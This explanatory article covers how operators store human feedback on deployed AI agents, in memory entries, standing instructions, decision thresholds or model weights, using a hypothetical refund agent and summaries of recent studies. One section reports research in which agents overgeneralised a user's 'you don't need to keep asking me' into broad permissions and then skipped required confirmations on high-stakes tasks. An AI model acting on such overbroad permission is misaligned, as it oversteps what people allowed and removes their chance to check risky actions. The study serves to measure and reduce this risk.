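# Turning human feedback on deployed AI agents into memory, decision thresholds or model weights

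## What human feedback on a deployed agent says, and where it can be stored

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with tools. It may look up an order, read a receipt and send a payment. People check some of this work and mark results wrong, rewrite them, or reverse what the agent did. To change how the agent handles later cases, the operator has to store that feedback in the system. The operator can add text to what the model reads, change the point at which the agent must ask a person, or train the model. Depending on the choice, the change may affect one customer or every user, and undoing it may take a minute or require a new round of tests.

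### How an agent works at run time

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model controls the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots. The model chooses among its tools as the task develops and detects when the work is complete. If something fails, it can stop and hand control back to the user.

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed during use. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* puts it, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning." When a reviewer explains a mistake to the agent, the weights don't change. The explanation still helps within that conversation, because the model reads the conversation so far each time it replies, but the explanation isn't carried over to the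 next conversation.

The model reads a prompt, which a surrounding program called the harness assembles for each session from the operator's instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request, and the results of tool calls as they come in. Text stored from an earlier session has no effect until something adds it to this prompt, and systems differ in what adds it.

The simplest method is to load a file at the start of every session. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent itself writes from the user's corrections and preferences. *Claude Code Memory*, an independent reference page, states that the agent loads the instruction files in full but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its own notes.

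A large store will not fit in the prompt, so someone or something has to select which items to include. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, leave the selection to the agent. Each item in their store has a title, some content, and a question that a future agent might ask during a task. An item reaches the prompt only if the agent chooses to run a search that finds it.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, have the harness supply past corrections instead. Their system turns the corrections into short imperative rules and ties each rule to the point in a task just before the mistake would happen. The harness adds some rules before the agent starts. It adds each of the others to the instructions for the next step when the agent's work so far resembles the situation that calls for that rule. They point out that matching by similarity of meaning can miss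 relevant rules. For example, a rule about writing "USD" next to amounts does not resemble a question about a particular company, although it applies to the answer. Their system therefore inserts formatting rules every time.

Text in a prompt influences what the model does but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's documentation describes both kinds of file as context rather than enforced configuration. It recommends blocking an action outright with a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does.

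A deployed agent also needs a rule for when to ask a person. In its guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent performs alone, those it notifies someone about, and those that wait for approval. AWS warns that people who have to review every action end up rubber-stamping them, and that with no review the agent's autonomy has no bounds. Large refunds are a standard case for requiring approval, and BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* gives them as an example of a decision an agent should pass to a person.

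A hypothetical refund agent at an online shop estimates the chance that each claim is invalid. If the chance is below its threshold of 10%, the agent pays the claim on its own; otherwise it asks a person. One afternoon it estimates a 6% chance that a $180 claim is invalid and pays it. The next morning, a reviewer reverses the payment.

### What each kind of feedback carries

That reversal is an override, a human decision that replaces the agent's in a live case. It settles the case but includes no reason. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a taxonomy that draws on 141 papers, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat an intervention as a binary signal of whether the person stepped in.

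A verdict is a judgement, often a single bit, that a finished piece of work was right or wrong. Tablan and colleagues give everyday examples, such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved, a later check passing, or a reviewer signing off the work. A verdict contains no information about how to change the work. When their agent fails a task and gets only the verdict, the system lets it record what to avoid but never what to do instead, because the agent has no way to verify an alternative. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gives the example of a user's "thanks, looks good", which judges the work but suggests no change to it, whereas an error message that points at a specific line yields a usable hint. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), which sorts customers' replies in real logs, has a category for people who reject a recommendation without saying what they would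 prefer.

When nobody states a verdict, many systems infer it from how people react, and the inferred verdict can be wrong. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), an automatic reader judged from the endings of 292 benchmark conversations whether the agent had succeeded, and 20 of its 34 "yes" readings followed failed tasks. It did well in retail, with a "yes" after 50% of the completed tasks and 6% of the failed ones. For airline tasks the figures were 6% and 30%, so a "yes" there was evidence of failure. Some airline tasks succeed only if the agent refuses the customer, which probably contributes to the errors. A refund agent would have the same problem, since people will rarely sound pleased when it rejects their invalid claims.

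A rating, such as two out of five, shows how well the reviewer thinks the agent did, but still not why. Two reviewers with the same opinion may also give different ratings.

A correction says what the agent should have done instead: "ask for an itemised receipt before you pay." A demonstration is a worked example, done by a person, of how to carry out the task. The two look alike, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates them formally. Write $\xi$ for a stretch of the agent's behaviour. A correction is a change $\Delta\xi$ to that stretch such that

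$$\xi + \Delta\xi > \xi,$$

where ">" means that the person prefers the changed version. A demonstration is a whole course of action $\bar{\xi}$ that comes from the expert's own way of working, $\bar{\xi} \sim \pi_e$, and does not depend on anything the agent did. So a correction locates the mistake but promises only an improvement, and the best course may be something else again. A demonstration is supposed to show a good course from beginning to end, but it leaves open which steps mattered. If the reviewer handles a claim by opening the order, checking the receipt and phoning the courier, one example can't settle whether the phone call was necessary or just her habit.

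A stated rule, such as "claims above $150 need an itemised receipt", covers cases that nobody has seen yet. Metz and colleagues classify this kind of descriptive feedback as feedback on features of behaviour, whereas the other kinds mostly concern particular instances. The rule's wording gives its scope but tends to omit exceptions that the speaker took for granted, and the rule rarely comes with proof that the speaker had the authority to make it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor add that qualifiers such as "for enterprise clients" must be kept when the feedback is stored, and that different people will correct the same behaviour in different directions.

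*Let Me Teach You* (2023) orders feedback by load, the total amount of information in it, from a single correct-or-incorrect bit, to the right answer, to the right answer with an explanation. Real reviewers mix these, often without writing a message. The experts in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) also edited files directly, adjusted the agent's plan, revised the criteria for checking its work and left comments in the margin. When the system adapted to all of these actions rather than only to messages, gains were 3.0% higher in writing and 7.6% higher in data visualisation. An operator who logs only the chat therefore loses some of the feedback, though how much will vary with the work.

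### Five destinations

Feedback can stay in the session where it arose, which is enough for a one-off instruction such as "send this label to her office address". It can be saved in memory, which is text stored outside the model that the system retrieves in later sessions and adds to the prompt. It can become a standing instruction, which is text included in the prompt of every session, such as a system prompt or a rules file. By this definition, the notes that Claude Code loads in every session are standing instructions, although Anthropic calls them memory. Feedback can also change the threshold, the score at which the agent stops acting alone and either asks a person or refuses. Finally, it can change the model's weights through training.

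The table compares the destinations. Reach is the range of users, tasks and sessions that one change affects. Legibility is how easily a person can see what changed.

| Destination | Reach | Speed | Legibility | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This session only | One conversation | Immediate | High: the text is in the transcript | Automatic when the session ends |
| Memory | Sessions that retrieve the item, for one user, a team or everyone on a shared store | From the next retrieval after writing | High for each item; lower for when it will surface | Delete or edit the item, and anything derived from it |
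| Standing instructions | Every session that loads the file | From the next session | High, while the file stays short | Restore the previous version |
| Threshold | Every decision that the agent scores against it | From the next decision | High: one number, though the number holds no reason | Set the old number again |
| Weights | Potentially every answer the model gives | Slow: data, training, then new tests | Low: nobody can read the lesson off the numbers | Reload earlier weights, which also removes whatever else the model learned since |

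The method in the last row is slow mostly because of the work needed to do it safely. Tablan and colleagues list the training infrastructure, the risk that the model loses older abilities, and the new round of evaluation and safety checks that every update requires.

Feedback comes from a few cases, but a change based on it can affect many, so a change's reach deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes this problem for edits to prompts, skills (reusable written procedures) and execution routines, where an edit can help the tasks that supplied the feedback but disrupt behaviour elsewhere that nobody was checking. Changes to weights have the widest reach, but changes to a rules file shared by a whole company come close.

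*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, strongly favors text for legibility and rollback. It recommends that agents keep persistent memories in natural language and write them through explicit tool calls, and that people be able to edit them freely. The post acknowledges that some lessons will fit more efficiently into weights. But text can be difficult to roll back fully. The store that Tablan and colleagues use merges near-duplicates into existing items and derives new items from clusters of old ones, so deleting the original note may not remove everything derived from it. Rollback of any kind also cannot recover a payment that the agent has already sent.

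### Where thresholds fit in two other schemes

Developers often categorize the places where feedback can be stored differently. Writing for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, Chase (2026) distinguishes three layers in *Continual learning for AI agents*. The model is the weights. The harness is the code that drives every instance of the agent, plus any instructions and tools that always come with it. Context is whatever configures the harness from outside, including instructions, skills and what people commonly call memory. For Claude Code, the model is one of Anthropic's Claude models, the harness is the Claude Code program, and the context includes the user's own instruction file.

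Context can change for the whole agent or separately for each user, team or organisation, either while the agent is working or afterwards, in a job that goes through many recent runs. Chase notes that training mostly happens for the whole agent, although in theory each user could have a small set of extra weights. His main worry about training is catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to get worse at old tasks when it trains on new ones.

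Chase does not mention thresholds, but his definitions determine where they belong. If the 10% limit is a line of code in every copy of the refund agent, it is part of the harness. If each shop sets its own limit in a configuration file, it is context. The limit is never part of the model, but the model produces the estimate that is compared with it. Retraining can shift those estimates, and the agent will then ask for help more or less often even though the limit is still 10%.

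Subramani gives the longer list in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of LessWrong posts with several co-authors. The list has five components that can receive lasting updates during deployment: the weights, the context window (the text the model can read at one time), memory banks, the scaffold and the tools. The scaffold is the program that calls the model, and roughly matches the code part of Chase's harness. Memory banks may hold ordinary sentences or neural activations, and the activations are about as hard to read as weights.

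On this list, a threshold normally sits in the scaffold, which compares the model's estimate with the limit. It could also sit in a tool, if the payment tool refuses any payment above the limit without a person's approval. An operator could instead write "ask a person if the risk is 10% or more" into the prompt, which puts the threshold in the context window. The model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing forces it to.

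### One reversed payment, five explanations

From the reversal alone, the operator of the refund agent learns that the shop took the $180 back. At least five explanations fit.

- The customer has a reseller account, and the shop's contract with resellers excludes refunds. This is a fact about one customer, and it belongs in memory under that account. As a standing instruction it would take up room in every other customer's session.
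- Since Monday the shop has required an itemised receipt for claims above $150, and nobody told the agent. A new rule for everyone belongs in the standing instructions. In this customer's memory it would leave all other claims as they were.
- The 6% estimate was sound, but the shop no longer wants to pay at that level of risk without a person looking. The threshold should come down, perhaps to 5%. A note asking the agent to "be more careful" would leave the amount of care to the model.
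- The receipt showed $18.00 and the agent read $180. No rule was missing and the customer was ordinary. If the model misreads receipts again and again, the fault is in its general ability, and the remedy is training the weights, on far more than this one example.
- The reviewer opened the wrong order. The payment was correct, the customer should have the money back, and nothing about the agent should change.

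Telling these apart takes an investigation. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases in a working product at Alibaba that answers questions about sports statistics. In both, a faulty database query gave the user a confident wrong answer, but the recommended fixes differed. In the first case, the system reported that the basketball player Kobe Bryant had 920 career regular-season wins, when the right figure, counting only games in which he appeared, was 836. The prompt had included the instruction to count only those games, but the model's query did not apply it, so Chen and colleagues recommended new training examples. In the second, the system ranked the wrong player first for career shooting accuracy because it required 2,000 attempted shots instead of the standard 2,000 successful ones. The written guidance had never stated that requirement, so they recommended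 editing the guidance.

Their order of checks would work fairly well for refunds. They first establish the facts from outside sources, then repeat the request in new sessions to see whether the error recurs, and then check whether the relevant rule was in the prompt before the agent acted. For the $180 claim, the operator would open the correct order, compare the receipt with the amount the agent read, and look for the receipt rule in that session's prompt. A threshold set too high is the only explanation that the operator cannot confirm by inspecting a single case. If the agent's estimates are accurate, about one in seventeen claims that it scores at 6% will be invalid, and the shop accepted such payments when it set the threshold at 10%. Lowering the threshold requires a pattern of losses or a decision by whoever is responsible for the risk.

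Checking the facts first also catches the reviewer's mistake before it is stored as a memory about an innocent customer. Sometimes the checks are inconclusive, for example because the receipt is missing and the reviewer can't remember the case. When findings do not yet justify a specific update, Chen and colleagues keep them in the investigation record with the open questions, and do not change the prompts or the model.

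## Storing corrections as memory

Suppose the refund agent's operator checks the $180 claim and finds that the reviewer was right, because since Monday the shop has required an itemised receipt for claims above $150. A shop can put a handful of such rules in the agent's standing instructions, but one with several hundred keeps them in a memory shared by all its refund sessions, and each session retrieves the few relevant to its claim.

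The system handles the receipt rule in seven steps. It captures the feedback, extracts a lesson from it, sets the lesson's scope, saves the lesson to the memory store, retrieves it in a later session, applies it, and at some point revises or deletes it.

### From a reviewer's remark to a stored rule

The reversal contains no reason, so the system has to capture what the reviewer said about it, such as "we needed an itemised receipt for this one." People mostly say such things to the agent or to each other, and rarely to the memory system. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that users can tell directly what to change. The system also searches recent conversations afterwards for replies in which the user corrected the agent. Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out that corrections often come in chains, and that only the final state matters.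 If the reviewer asks for a receipt on Monday and adds on Tuesday that a card slip doesn't count, the store should keep only the rule as it stood on Tuesday.

Next the system has to distil a lesson. Tablan and colleagues have the agent that handled the task do this in one extra turn after the conversation ends. Their system discards anything the agent tries to save earlier, because the agent may be confident but wrong mid-task. After a failure that comes with a correction, the agent also receives a computed list of differences between what it did and what it should have done. After a success, it receives a list of the actions that changed the database, because the last event in a conversation, often a transfer or a goodbye, is rarely the one that solved the problem.

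For the $180 claim, the list of differences would show one missing action, the request for an itemised receipt. The agent would then write an entry like this:

> WHEN a customer claims a refund of more than $150 and has not supplied an itemised receipt, THEN ask for an itemised receipt before paying.

Tablan and colleagues prescribe this WHEN–THEN form. Most of their other rules for writing keep the agent from adding things for which it has no evidence:

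- The WHEN part names the customer's goal and some observable behaviour that sets this situation apart from similar ones.
- The THEN part copies the correct action exactly, including every value that matters. A program looks for missing values, and if it finds any, it rejects the entry and returns the list to the agent.
- The agent adds no exceptions or alternatives of its own, and gives no reason unless a tool result in the conversation supports it.
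- The agent leaves out names and account numbers.
- Rules that rest on a success or a correction carry the label "VERIFIED RULE", and the agent may not contradict or weaken them later.

They allow one exception to that last rule. If two situations look alike but call for different actions, the agent merges the two rules into one entry with a branch for each. Suppose the reviewer later approves a $200 refund without a receipt because the courier has confirmed that the parcel is lost. With two separate entries, the agent would have contradictory instructions in the next session. With the merged entry, it pays if the courier has confirmed the loss and otherwise asks for the receipt.

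In a later session, the entry has to reach the prompt and then affect what the agent does. At the start of each conversation, Tablan and colleagues' system reminds the agent to search its memory once it has the facts of the case, and to search again if the situation changes. Before any important action, the agent has to reread the verified rules it found and either follow them or state why they don't apply. The agent can still ignore these instructions, because they are only text. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system for coding agents, which also runs checks during the task wherever it can check reliably. The receipt rule would suit such a check, because a few lines of code can compare the amount with $150 and look for a receipt on file.

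Rules also go out of date. If the shop raises its limit to $200, a search may return both the old and the new entry. *MindMemOS* handles this with an offline job called dreaming. The job gathers the entries about one subject, looks for duplicates and contradictions, moves outdated entries to an archive that ordinary searches skip, and records which entry replaced which. On a test of contradictory facts, accuracy rose from 0.377 to 0.459 with GPT-4o mini and from 0.545 to 0.585 with GPT-5 mini, and the job archived about a fifth of the entries.

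However, that test counts the most recent statement as correct even when it is false. In the paper's example, the job archives the true statement that Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin* because a later entry connects him with *The Fairly OddParents*. If a team always kept the newest entry, one mistaken correction from a reviewer would replace a correct rule.

### How far a lesson should reach

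The scope of an entry depends mostly on its WHEN part. The table shows what would happen to three claims without receipts under four wordings of the receipt rule.

| WHEN a customer claims… | $20 claim | Claim of exactly $150 | $165 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a refund" | Needless request | Needless request | Correct request |
| "$150 or more" | No request, correct | Needless request | Correct request |
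| "more than $150" | No request, correct | No request, correct | Correct request |
| "$180 for headphones" | No request, correct | No request, correct | Pays without the receipt |

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define the first kind of fault formally. Let $H$ be the history in which the agent learned something, and $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ the set of situations in which the lesson is warranted. Let $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ be the set of situations that the wording of the entry $m$ covers. The entry is too broad if

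$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset,$$

which means that at least one situation falls under the wording but not under the lesson. If nine claims in ten are for $150 or less, the wording "a refund" misfires on nine claims in ten. The headphones entry has the opposite fault, since $\operatorname{sc}(H)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(m)$ is not empty. This fault is usually easier to notice, because the agent repeats a mistake that the reviewer has already seen once. An entry that is too broad causes trouble in cases that nobody connects with the original correction.

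Agents that write their own notes tend to make them too broad. Liang and colleagues had several Claude models carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. Another model rated 599 of these notes on a five-level scale and judged 93.0% of them broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on average. In a variant where the user asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

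The team then put the permission notes into the prompt for simulated high-stakes tasks, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped this step in 66% to 81% of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both skipped it in under 1%.

Better wording would solve only part of this. In another condition, the agents received the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note. A transcript doesn't broaden what was said, yet the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%. So agents overgeneralize when they apply lessons as well as when they write them. Ratings of the notes' breadth also didn't consistently predict unsafe actions, so an operator can't rely on reading the entries to find the risky ones. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke harm and tested mostly Claude models, so a shop shouldn't expect these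 exact rates, but it should still expect a remark about one small case to affect large ones.

Explicit conditions seem to help. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) stores each correction with a separate field for the conditions under which it applies. The corrections come from automated tests rather than people, but the problem of scope is the same. In one example, an agent writes "age > 18" in a database query that should find people aged at least 18. The stored correction changes this to "age >= 18", and its condition limits it to requests that include the boundary value. A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost identical, but applying the correction there would introduce an error. On such look-alike tasks, the rate of harmful use was 11.8% with the condition field and 34.2% without it.

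In another test, Pu and colleagues gave agents corrections that were valid in their original context but didn't apply to the decision at hand. These agents scored about one point lower than agents that retrieved nothing. When the corrections were matched to the right decisions, scores rose by 18.5 points for one agent design and 8.2 for another. Valid corrections can therefore be useless if the system retrieves them without regard to when they apply.

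Deciding where the condition should come from is harder. A single reversed $180 claim is compatible with a limit of $100, $150 or $175, so the agent can't work out the shop's limit by reflecting on the reversal alone. Somebody has to ask the reviewer or look up the policy. It can also be unclear whom a lesson covers. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a user who rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson might hold for that session, that user, a group of similar users or everyone, and a wrong choice can apply one person's preference to other people's agents.

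When an entry causes harm, the repair depends on whether its content or its scope is at fault. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one case of each. In the first, an entry allowed an agent to put down a ball only if the target location was "valid", which the agent had no way to observe, so it kept picking the ball up and dropping it. Narrowing the entry's scope would have left the unusable condition in place, so the content had to change. In the second, an entry about naming only a film's primary director led to a bad answer on a question it wasn't meant for. The system left that entry's text unchanged because rewriting it might have made it less effective on the questions where it was useful.

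The refund agent's rule "ask for a receipt if the claim is suspicious" has a content problem, because reviewers would disagree about which claims it covers. If the agent retrieves the receipt rule when a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, only the rule's WHEN part needs fixing.

### Testing verdicts and corrections on banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues measured how much such entries improve an agent's work on the banking part of the τ-bench benchmark. In each of the 97 banking tasks, a language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent passes if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. The agent receives no business rules in advance and has to search about 700 policy documents. It could search them in every condition, including the one with no memory, so the comparison shows what memory adds to ordinary document search.

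The agent went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. Its memory started empty. In one condition, the agent received only a one-bit verdict after each task. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In the third, it had no memory. Claude Sonnet 5 ran only in the no-memory and corrections conditions, to limit cost.

| Model | Feedback stored | Single-trial success | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
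|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 0.064 | 13 of 97 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 0.103 | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 0.170 | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.248 | 40 of 97 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 0.397 | 62 of 97 | 0.83 |

Single-trial success is the share of all conversations that the agent passed. The hold rate is the chance that a task passed in one trial is passed again in the next. Without memory, nothing carries over between trials, so the figures of 0.61 and 0.70 reflect only that some tasks are easier than others.

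Mistral Large passed similar numbers of tasks in the first trial of all three conditions (6, 5 and 9). With corrections, it passed 18, 16 and 23 in the next three trials, while with verdicts it reached 14 by the fourth trial. Corrections were particularly useful for the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them with corrections and 5 with verdicts. A likely reason is that an agent that gets only verdicts still has to find the right action by itself.

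The gains from corrections were less stable. In the published trial-by-trial results, an agent with verdicts repeated a success in 23 of 26 chances, and an agent with corrections did so in 28 of 43. The latter rate, 0.65, is barely above the 0.61 for Mistral Large with no memory. Of the 32 tasks the agent solved with corrections, it passed seven only once, in one of the first three trials, and failed them in every later trial.

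One likely reason is that the two memories contain lessons about different tasks. Verdicts preserve solutions the agent found itself, so those tasks were within its ability. Corrections supply solutions to tasks it couldn't work out, and even when an entry is correct, the agent may fail to find it or to carry out every step the next time. The gap between the two hold rates is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.47. Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher hold rate for corrected solutions, at 0.83.

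The benchmark's strictest score counts a task only if the agent passes all four trials, and all three Mistral conditions tie at 0.031 on it. The score is badly suited to this design because a task the agent fails in the first trial, while the memory is still empty, scores zero even if the agent passes the other three.

Tablan and colleagues also froze the memories built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Mistral Large's pass rate rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Claude's memory, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral's. Mistral Large also did better with Claude's memory than with its own. This is partly because Claude's memory was full from the first trial while Mistral's started empty, but even in its best trial with its own memory, Mistral Large passed only 23 of 97 tasks (0.237). An organisation that changes models can apparently keep much of the value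 of its old memory.

### Rules or remembered answers?

Since the agent meets each task four times, it may simply be storing the answers. Tablan and colleagues give two replies to this objection. First, the entries describe situations that the agent has to recognise in a new conversation, with a simulated customer who phrases things differently each time and whose hidden goal never enters the memory. Second, the entries also help a different model, so they aren't just shortcuts that work for only one model.

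The first reply is partly convincing, because recognising a situation is part of the work, and an agent that only matched exact wording would have failed. The second is weaker than it looks. The other model faced the same 97 tasks, so a list of answers would have helped it too if it could read the list.

The first trial gives more direct evidence that a lesson from one task did little for another. Late in that trial, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents did no better on the tasks that came then than agents with no memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own decisive rule, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't measure how well lessons carry over to new types of task. The study does show that an agent can learn to handle a situation that recurs. That would cover the receipt rule, since the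 shop will see more claims above $150, but the study gives the shop no reason to expect better judgement on new kinds of claim.

Other limits affect how the numbers can be applied. The benchmark's verdicts and corrections are always right, whereas the refund reviewer might have opened the wrong order. Each condition ran only once, so the published intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not variation between runs. The authors work for The Memory Company, which sells the memory system they tested, although they have released the test program and the data.

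Memory seems to have done little damage to what the agent could already do. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large solved at least once without memory, it solved 10 with corrections and 11 with verdicts. Chance alone could produce losses of that size, but moderate damage would be hard to detect with only 13 tasks.

### From one question to the next

Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* comes closer to testing whether a correction helps with new questions. Databricks sells data and AI software, including an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. In the running example, a user asks how to get the week number from a date, and the assistant suggests a function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the company's users prefer. An expert replies that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The assistant should apply this correction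 when a user later asks about the difference between two dates, but ignore it when someone asks which of two charting tools to use.

The assistant keeps all past feedback in a memory and retrieves what seems relevant to each new question. It also has to decide which of its parts each piece of feedback applies to. For the date question, it adds PostgreSQL to both the document search and the instructions for writing the answer. If it added PostgreSQL only to the writing instructions, it could write a PostgreSQL answer from documents about another system.

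Databricks tested this on questions about its own documentation, using up to 32 pieces of feedback. Language models scored the answers to questions that had received no feedback. The share of answers that met the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and a separate score for factual completeness rose by 12 percentage points. Some improvement appeared after four pieces of feedback.

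These are large gains from little feedback, and they carry over to new questions, which the banking study couldn't show. But the test was favourable in one respect, because Databricks wrote the feedback from a defined set of expectations and then scored adherence against expert expectations too. If the experts want the same few things from most answers, 32 remarks can cover much of what they want. A refund agent would need many more if each case depended on a different contract clause. Databricks also doesn't report how often the assistant applied a remark where it didn't belong, which matters as much as the gain to an operator worried about scope.

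### A separate memory for each user

The receipt rule applies to every customer, but many corrections concern only one person. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that researchers at Meta, Princeton and Duke built for such corrections. It keeps separate short notes for each user, so one customer's preference can't affect another customer's agent, but every new user starts with an empty memory.

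PAHF collects feedback before and after the agent acts. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user before acting. If the user objects to the result, the agent takes a correction. In both cases, a language model checks whether the reply contains anything worth keeping, so that "thank you" doesn't become a note. It then condenses the reply into a short text and compares it with the user's most similar existing note. If the similarity exceeds a set level, the model merges the two into a note that replaces the old one. Otherwise, it adds a new note.

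The paper illustrates the scope problem with a user named Kate. She tells the agent that she likes Coke, so it serves her Coke when she is sleepy. She corrects it, because she prefers tea at those times. Later her taste changes to coffee, but the agent still brings tea. Asking in advance would not have prevented the last mistake, because the agent had a clear note and saw no reason to ask.

The tests used 40 simulated users with tasks around a home or office, such as fetching a drink, and 20 who shopped online. The agent first learned each user's preferences from feedback, then had to handle new requests using only its notes. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and tested it again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent got right.

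| Feedback available while learning | Home and office, original preferences | Home and office, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the home and office tasks, the agent that could only ask questions scored 35.7% after the preferences changed, worse than the agent without memory. Its outdated notes removed the ambiguity that would have made it ask. This didn't happen in shopping, where the same agent scored 56.0% and the agent without memory scored 27.0%. Corrections accounted for most of the improvement in both settings. Asking questions added only a small benefit in the final tests, and for changed preferences in the home and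 office tasks that benefit was within the margin of error. Questions were more useful early on, when they prevented mistakes that the user would otherwise have had to correct.

Liang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of mistakes. Over $T$ tasks, let the user's preferences change at most $K$ times, let a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks be ambiguous, and let the agent ask up to $k$ questions on each ambiguous task, where each question has $m$ answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

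$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

The first term comes from corrections, since the agent makes one mistake after each change and then updates its note. The second comes from questions, each of which divides the remaining risk by $m$. With 1,000 tasks, three changes of preference, 200 ambiguous tasks and two yes-or-no questions each, and ignoring constant factors, the expression gives $3 + 200/4 = 53$. The first term assumes that one correction fixes the note completely. This is optimistic, because the agent could have recorded Kate's reply about tea as "prefers tea" and been wrong the next morning.

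All of these users were simulated, and they gave clear feedback. In the shopping tests, a program identified the exact product feature that made the choice wrong. Real customers rarely give such specific feedback, and many will just return the product.

### Corrections meant for one task

A reviewer who writes "skip the receipt this time, I've spoken to her" is correcting the agent, but the remark should not become a rule. Before changing the store, *MindMemOS* has a language model sort the corrections found in ordinary conversation into three categories, based on how long each should last. For the refund agent, the categories would work as follows.

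- Task-temporary: "skip the receipt this time." The system adds no lasting entry. It can still use the remark to correct or delete an entry that wrongly turned an earlier one-off into a rule, such as "this customer never needs a receipt."
- Scenario-specific: "for resellers, check the contract first." The system stores the remark together with the condition that it applies to resellers.
- Long-term: "we don't refund gift cards." The system stores it as a lasting fact or constraint.

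The system then looks up existing entries on the same subject and decides whether to add a new entry, update or delete an old one, or change nothing. Long-term corrections often contradict existing entries, and without this step the agent would keep both.

The last two categories overlap. The receipt rule is permanent shop policy, but it applies only above $150. An agent that filed it as long-term and dropped that condition would have produced the first wording in the earlier table. It is probably safer to record duration and conditions separately for every entry.

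*MindMemOS* illustrates the feedback step with one case from a benchmark about personal preferences. A user wants some company on a free Saturday afternoon without tiring herself out, and the agent has to predict which invitation she would accept. Before feedback, the agent retrieved notes that she wanted to meet more people and liked flexible plans, and it chose a board-game afternoon with two or three friends. Her earlier remarks showed that groups tired her and that she preferred meeting one person, with an easy way to leave. After feedback, the system had a new entry about how to explain her plans to friends, limited to that situation. The agent's search also retrieved more specific notes about her preferences, and it correctly chose coffee and a visit to a thrift store with one friend.

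The authors acknowledge that this single case doesn't establish an overall gain, and they publish no error rate for the sorting itself. Some remarks would be difficult for anyone to sort. "No receipt needed for her" could be a favour on one claim or a standing arrangement with a trusted customer. The agent should ask the reviewer which one she meant, which takes her a few seconds and can avoid a year of paying claims under the wrong rule.

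## Adjusting the threshold at which an agent asks a person

The receipt rule works because the agent can see whether a claim exceeds $150 and whether a receipt is on file. Many invalid claims can't be identified from facts like these, so the shop has to rely on the agent's estimate of the risk and set a threshold above which a person reviews the claim. Feedback can improve this threshold, but doing so takes far more feedback than writing a memory entry. People's approvals, the easiest feedback to collect, can also move the threshold in the wrong direction.

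### Scores, thresholds, rules and permissions

The score is the agent's estimate for one claim, such as the 6% chance that the $180 claim was invalid. The threshold is the number the shop compares the score with, which has been 10% so far. A written rule, such as the receipt requirement, applies whatever the score. A permission limits what the agent can do at all. If the shop bars the agent from changing customers' bank details, a low score doesn't lift that ban.

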